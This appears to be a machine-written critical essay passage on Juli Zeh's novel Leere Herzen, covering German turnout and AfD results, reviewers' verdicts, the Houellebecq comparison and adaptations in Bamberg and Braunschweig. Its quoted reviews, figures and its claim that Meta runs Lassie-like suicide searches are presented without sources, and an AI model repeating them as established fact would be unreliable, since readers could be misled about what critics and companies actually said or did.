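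The answer depends on which harm one has in mind. The people who go through Britta's tests are victims of the program Lassie and the two people who use it. The loss of the committees is a political harm unrelated to Lassie. The second reading covers more of the book, including the dinner, the admission and the coup, which a reader interested only in data would have to treat as background. It also helps to explain how the Bridge could exist, since people who ignore politics are unlikely to notice who is watching them. Rowohlt Theater Verlag traces the business idea to Britta's cynicism and describes a state that has kept expanding its surveillance powers.

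There may be a closer connection. Alt ends with a line from Zeh's *Spieltrieb*, according to which people are most predictable when they act pragmatically. Britta is proudest of her pragmatism. In another passage that Alt quotes, she looks in a mirror and is pleased to see a woman who eats, loves and exercises in moderation, and whose life will go on in a straight line to the end. She has spent years becoming someone whose behaviour a program could forecast fairly easily.

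### German voters since 2017

Real elections are a rough test of Zeh's diagnosis. Alt thinks the CCC strongly resembles the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), Germany's main right-wing populist party. If such a party rose because comfortable people were apathetic, one might expect it to do best when turnout is low.

The official results look different. In September 2017, two months before the novel came out, turnout in the federal election was 76.2 per cent, up from 71.5 per cent four years earlier, and the AfD entered the Bundestag for the first time with 12.6 per cent. In 2021 turnout hardly changed and the AfD fell to a little over 10 per cent. In February 2025, the year in which the novel is set, turnout rose to 82.5 per cent, the highest since reunification, and the AfD's share doubled to 20.8 per cent. The party came second and went into opposition.

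These turnout figures count against Britta's claim that people like her are to blame and the extremists are not. A party can also rise because its supporters are enthusiastic, and the figures suggest that many Germans have been far from indifferent. But turnout only measures whether people vote every few years, and the dinner guests' failures mostly come between elections. Someone who voted in 2025 could be just as vague as Janina about what a parliamentary advisory board does. National totals also reveal little about the prosperous, liberal people Zeh has in mind, because they are a small part of the electorate.

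In *Fragen zu "Corpus Delicti"*, Zeh says that dystopias exaggerate present developments to make them easier to see, rather than predict the future. She was talking about *Corpus Delicti*, but she adds that there, as in many of her other books, she was trying to capture the spirit of the time. This answers the objection that no populist party like the novel's CCC governed Germany in 2025. The turnout figures still count against the novel, because a description of the present can be wrong too, and Germans were already returning to the polls when *Leere Herzen* appeared. Zeh had become more involved herself, joining the Social Democrats in 2017.

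## How critics judged the book

Reviewers of the English translation gave the novel anything from full marks to two stars out of five. Flynn, writing for the national security site the Cipher Brief, gave it four trench coats out of four. M. A. Orthofer of the Complete Review gave it a B, and Mal Warwick on Books gave it two stars. No reviewer complained much about the pace. Orthofer and Tara Cheesman, who reviewed the novel for Barrelhouse in the summer of 2020, enjoyed how quickly it moves despite their serious objections to it.

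### The premise

Orthofer finds the premise "a bit far-fetched", partly on ethical grounds and partly because the authorities leave the Bridge alone for so long. Zeh anticipates the practical objection by having a character raise it with Britta. The ethical objection is harder to answer, because Zeh wants readers to take Britta's moral choices seriously late in the book, and Orthofer thinks it is too late for that once readers have accepted a clinic that sells its patients.

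Mal Warwick on Books also finds the premise hard to believe, and quotes a line in defence of Britta's trade, "Assisting suicide is not a crime." This is a poor defence, because helping people to die is different from supplying attackers to groups that may harm others, however strict Britta's rules about casualties are. When the novel came out, German law also punished anyone who offered help with suicide as a regular service, until the Federal Constitutional Court struck down that provision in February 2020. Zeh is a lawyer and presumably knew this, so the line probably reflects how Britta and Babak reassure themselves more than it reflects the law.

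Flynn, on the other hand, writes of "an all too believable future". Few reviewers could be better placed to judge whether the Bridge would work. Flynn spent thirty years at the CIA, ran its stations in several countries and served as executive director of its Counterterrorism Center, and has probably seen how extremist groups find recruits. Clandestine officers also have to spot promising strangers, test them and keep the whole process secret, much as Britta does.

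But Flynn's phrase describes only the world the characters live in, with its crumbling alliances and populist government. Flynn, a former CIA officer, is well informed about the prospects of German democracy but not an authority on them. Flynn does call the plot twists logical and raises no objection to the agency, but this is weak support for its plausibility, because a reviewer who is enjoying a thriller has little reason to check whether such a business could exist. The two critics therefore disagree less than their marks suggest, since a reader can believe in the CCC without believing in the Bridge.

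Orthofer also thinks the book is under-developed. The main example, a good one, is that Zeh describes a society drifting towards suicide but explains little about why. Publishers Weekly attributes the depression Britta profits from to budget cuts, France's departure from the EU and a financial crisis, but this is hard to reconcile with the comfortable Germany of the novel. The missing explanation affects the program as well as the mood, since Lassie's task would be easier if many more people wanted to die.

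No critic seems to find the Lassie algorithm implausible. Orthofer finds other things in the novel hard to believe, but says Zeh has fun imagining how the operation works and quotes a passage about the program at some length. Flynn gives it one sentence. Publishers Weekly treats it as central and credits it to Britta, although Babak wrote it. Kirkus Reviews and Cheesman never mention it. Kirkus Reviews attributes the agency's success to careful screening and preparation, and Cheesman to Britta's indifference to causes, which lets her sell to everyone.

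The critics all have more to say about nationalism, complacent liberals and the end of the EU than about Lassie, the program that finds suicidal people online. This is understandable in 2019, when Britain was about to leave the EU and a program that searches the internet was no longer much of a novelty. They were sceptical about the secret business, but research on predicting suicide suggests that a program as accurate as Lassie is harder to imagine than a secret business with corrupt or complicit protection.

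In *Kontrafaktik der Gegenwart*, the German literary scholar Navratil (2022) names *Leere Herzen* among the bleak visions of the future in recent German fiction. Navratil uses the word "Kontrafaktik" for stories that alter real facts in a significant way, and offers a different test of credibility: whether readers recognise the facts behind the story. The same test applies to the parable that Kunicki sees in the novel. Readers can easily recognise the facts behind the CCC. The Bridge has no single model, but readers can recognise the kind of start-up that makes a business of other people's misery and calls itself a service. If that is enough, Orthofer's objection counts more against the book as a thriller than against its argument.

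### Satire and comedy

Adam Sternbergh reviewed the translation for The New York Times in July 2019. He found both the accuracy of the novel's satire and its diagnosis of modern malaise chilling, and thought the book less facile than it first appears. Cheesman thinks it feels like satire apart from "the complete absence of anything resembling comedy", and wonders what genre it belongs to if it isn't satire.

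Sternbergh and Cheesman may be using the word "satire" differently. Sternbergh praises the novel as accurate and chilling, which it can be without jokes, whereas Cheesman thinks comedy is essential to satire. By Sternbergh's standard, Zeh succeeds if readers recognise themselves at Britta's dinner table and feel uncomfortable, even if they don't laugh.

Other critics did find the book funny. Kirkus Reviews credits Zeh with "a provocative sense of humor", and Flynn finds the book considerably funnier than Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, though that novel has little humor. Even Cheesman's examples are fairly comic. Britta's contact in the Islamic State is obsessed with *Game of Thrones*, and her contact in Green Power is a homeless man who carries everything he owns under a huge rain poncho. His name is G. Flossen, which, said quickly, sounds like the German word for "flowed". Cheesman would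 happily read more about both men. Zeh probably did write jokes that didn't work for Cheesman, and a pun like this one is unlikely to work in English.

Cheesman's other complaint, that Zeh's message about complacency is muddled, is more convincing. She takes the target to be a "neoliberal elite" and notes that Zeh is cynical about these people but sentimental in odd places. Satirists usually keep their distance from their targets, but Zeh stays so close to Britta that Kirkus Reviews can admire the book as a character study of a wife and mother with a terrible job. Readers who have worried about Britta for the whole novel may find it hard to condemn her at the end.

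Whether that is a fault depends on what the reader wants. Alt describes Zeh's fiction as often ambiguous, and Orthofer likes the uncertainty about the right choice. A reader who wants a clear warning about complacency will side with Cheesman. But people like Britta would also find a clear warning easier to agree with and then ignore, as they agree with most criticism of the CCC.

### The writing and the comparison with Houellebecq

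Jacqueline Thör reviewed the German original for Die Zeit in November 2017. She thought Zeh had cleverly portrayed the contradictions of the society she lives in, and called the structure experimental. But she criticized the language and narration, which she thought relied too heavily on rhetorical devices and quick-fire direct speech.

Critics of the English edition were kinder about the prose, possibly because they were reading John Cullen's translation. Cheesman largely credits Cullen's straightforward style for balancing serious subjects against the "abject silliness" of the plot. Kirkus Reviews finds something of Joan Didion, the American essayist known for her cool detachment, in lines such as "It's been years since anyone has known what to think."

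The fast dialogue that bothered Thör helps make the book resemble a screenplay. Cheesman compares the chapters to scenes on a storyboard and thinks a decent scriptwriter could turn them into a Netflix series within a week. She likens the twenty or thirty pages in the safe house, where the three fugitives gather supplies, quarrel, break down and recover, to a montage. Orthofer finds those pages too predictable. Cheesman also enjoys the melodrama around Julietta, whose hair gets almost as much attention as a separate character would.

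Orthofer finds the story too breezy for its weighty material, complaining that the novel "practically screams, on every page: relevant!", that the villains are more than a little silly, and that Zeh hurries through the moral questions as fast as through the action. This complaint would apply to many successful novels. The scholar Moritz Baßler, whom Navratil cites, calls the combination of heavy subjects and effortless reading "popular realism" and considers it the dominant way of telling stories today. It suits a writer who wants to reach people who avoid the news, but those readers may finish the book as quickly and comfortably as they would any other thriller.

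Orthofer exempts from his criticism the scenes with family and friends and the day-to-day running of the agency, which he considers the most successful part of the book. Zeh also uses these scenes to show how Britta's circle lives with the CCC. Her evidence against indifferent citizens is therefore in the part that even a lukewarm critic admires, while the coup, which is supposed to force a decision, depends on the silly villains.

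Thör judged *Leere Herzen* to be the German equivalent of *Submission*, a 2015 novel by the French writer Michel Houellebecq. According to dtv's *Unterwerfung*, that novel follows a lonely professor of literature with no interest in politics, who watches the established parties ally with a Muslim party in 2022 to keep out the far-right Front National. The Muslim party's leader becomes president, French society gradually changes, and the professor has to find his place in it.

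Britta and the professor François are both educated and comfortable, both ignore politics until it disturbs their private lives, and both live under a government that came to power through an election. *Unterwerfung als Konversion* (Nonnenmacher, 2016) treats François's religious conversion as an "as-if" conversion and compares it with that of Joris-Karl Huysmans, François's favourite writer. Britta's agreement with everything at the end of her story seems similarly convenient.

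The two novels differ more in their politics. Houellebecq's established parties give way to stop the far right, whereas in Zeh's Germany the populists have already won and there is no unfamiliar religion to blame, so Zeh's readers have fewer excuses. Britta must also choose whether to defend a government or let others overthrow it, a more demanding choice than any François faces in dtv's summary. Still, others have found Thör's comparison useful. Navratil paired Zeh and Houellebecq in a 2019 essay on political writing that departs from realism. Nonnenmacher observes that *Submission* provokes its readers about Islam in France without taking a clear position, which is close to what Cheesman says about Zeh and complacency.

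### A plot too tidy for 2020

Cheesman's review appeared a year after the translation, and she thinks the events of that year weakened the book. It had seemed ruthlessly nihilistic in August 2019, before Brexit, the hearings on Trump's impeachment, the killing of George Floyd and COVID-19.

She compares the novel with the television remake of *Heathers*. The network cancelled the remake because school shootings had made the story too painful, then eventually showed a milder version. She argues that events have instead made *Empty Hearts* too mild. Everything in its plot has a reason, and even the worst characters act logically, whereas in 2020 normal life had collapsed through events that made no sense. The tidy plot makes the novel more entertaining but lowers the stakes.

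Cheesman's description is fair to the conspiracy but less fair to the CCC, which isn't meant to resemble a pandemic. Governments that weaken democratic institutions usually do it in an orderly way, with laws, budgets and reasons, and the fifth efficiency package is plausible because it is dull. Cheesman was also writing in an exceptionally chaotic summer, when almost any well-made plot would have looked too neat.

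She and Mal Warwick on Books both place the story two decades in the future, but it is set in 2025, eight years after the German publication. The mistake matters because a collapse that takes twenty years can feel "comfortingly speculative", in Cheesman's phrase, while one that takes eight is more alarming.

Now that 2025 has passed, readers can compare the novel's setting with what happened, as the first reviewers couldn't. Zeh was right that Britain would leave the EU, though its voters had already chosen to when she was writing. But France has stayed, and Trump, whom the novel treats as a figure of the past, began a second term in January 2025. Germany's nearest equivalent to the CCC was in opposition that year. The political background was a poor forecast, but the program was a much better one, since Meta now routinely runs similar searches. Cheesman judged the book by how well it kept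 up with reality but didn't discuss the program, which was the one element starting to come true.

### Bamberg and Braunschweig

Cheesman's Netflix series hasn't appeared, but the E.T.A.-Hoffmann-Theater in Bamberg had staged the novel by January 2019, seven months before the English translation came out. Florian Welle reviewed the production for the Süddeutsche Zeitung under the headline "Die Welt in Schieflage" (roughly "The world off balance").

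Two years later, the Technical University of Braunschweig, in the city where the novel is set, proposed *Leere Herzen* for "Eine Uni – ein Buch", a competition in which universities choose one book for everybody to read. The university was one of ten winners and says the prize was 10,000 euros. The organisers took their main question from the novel's dedication, "Da. So seid ihr." ("There. That's what you're like."), and asked whether people really are like that.

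Eckart Voigts, the professor who wrote the application, calls the book a dystopian satire and a critical portrait of German morals in 2025. He lists artificial intelligence first among its themes, ahead of terrorism, urban planning and disenchantment with politics, so he gives the program more prominence than most reviewers did. The organisers invited a software engineer to the main discussion, along with professors of urban planning, international relations and German literature. A seminar was to develop an app for literary treasure hunts around the city, following Zeh and older writers such as Lessing and Wilhelm Raabe.

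The shared reading began on the university square on 26 October 2021. Each volunteer read one page aloud on video, and people who couldn't come could ask for a page by email. The organisers planned to edit the clips into a reading of the whole novel.
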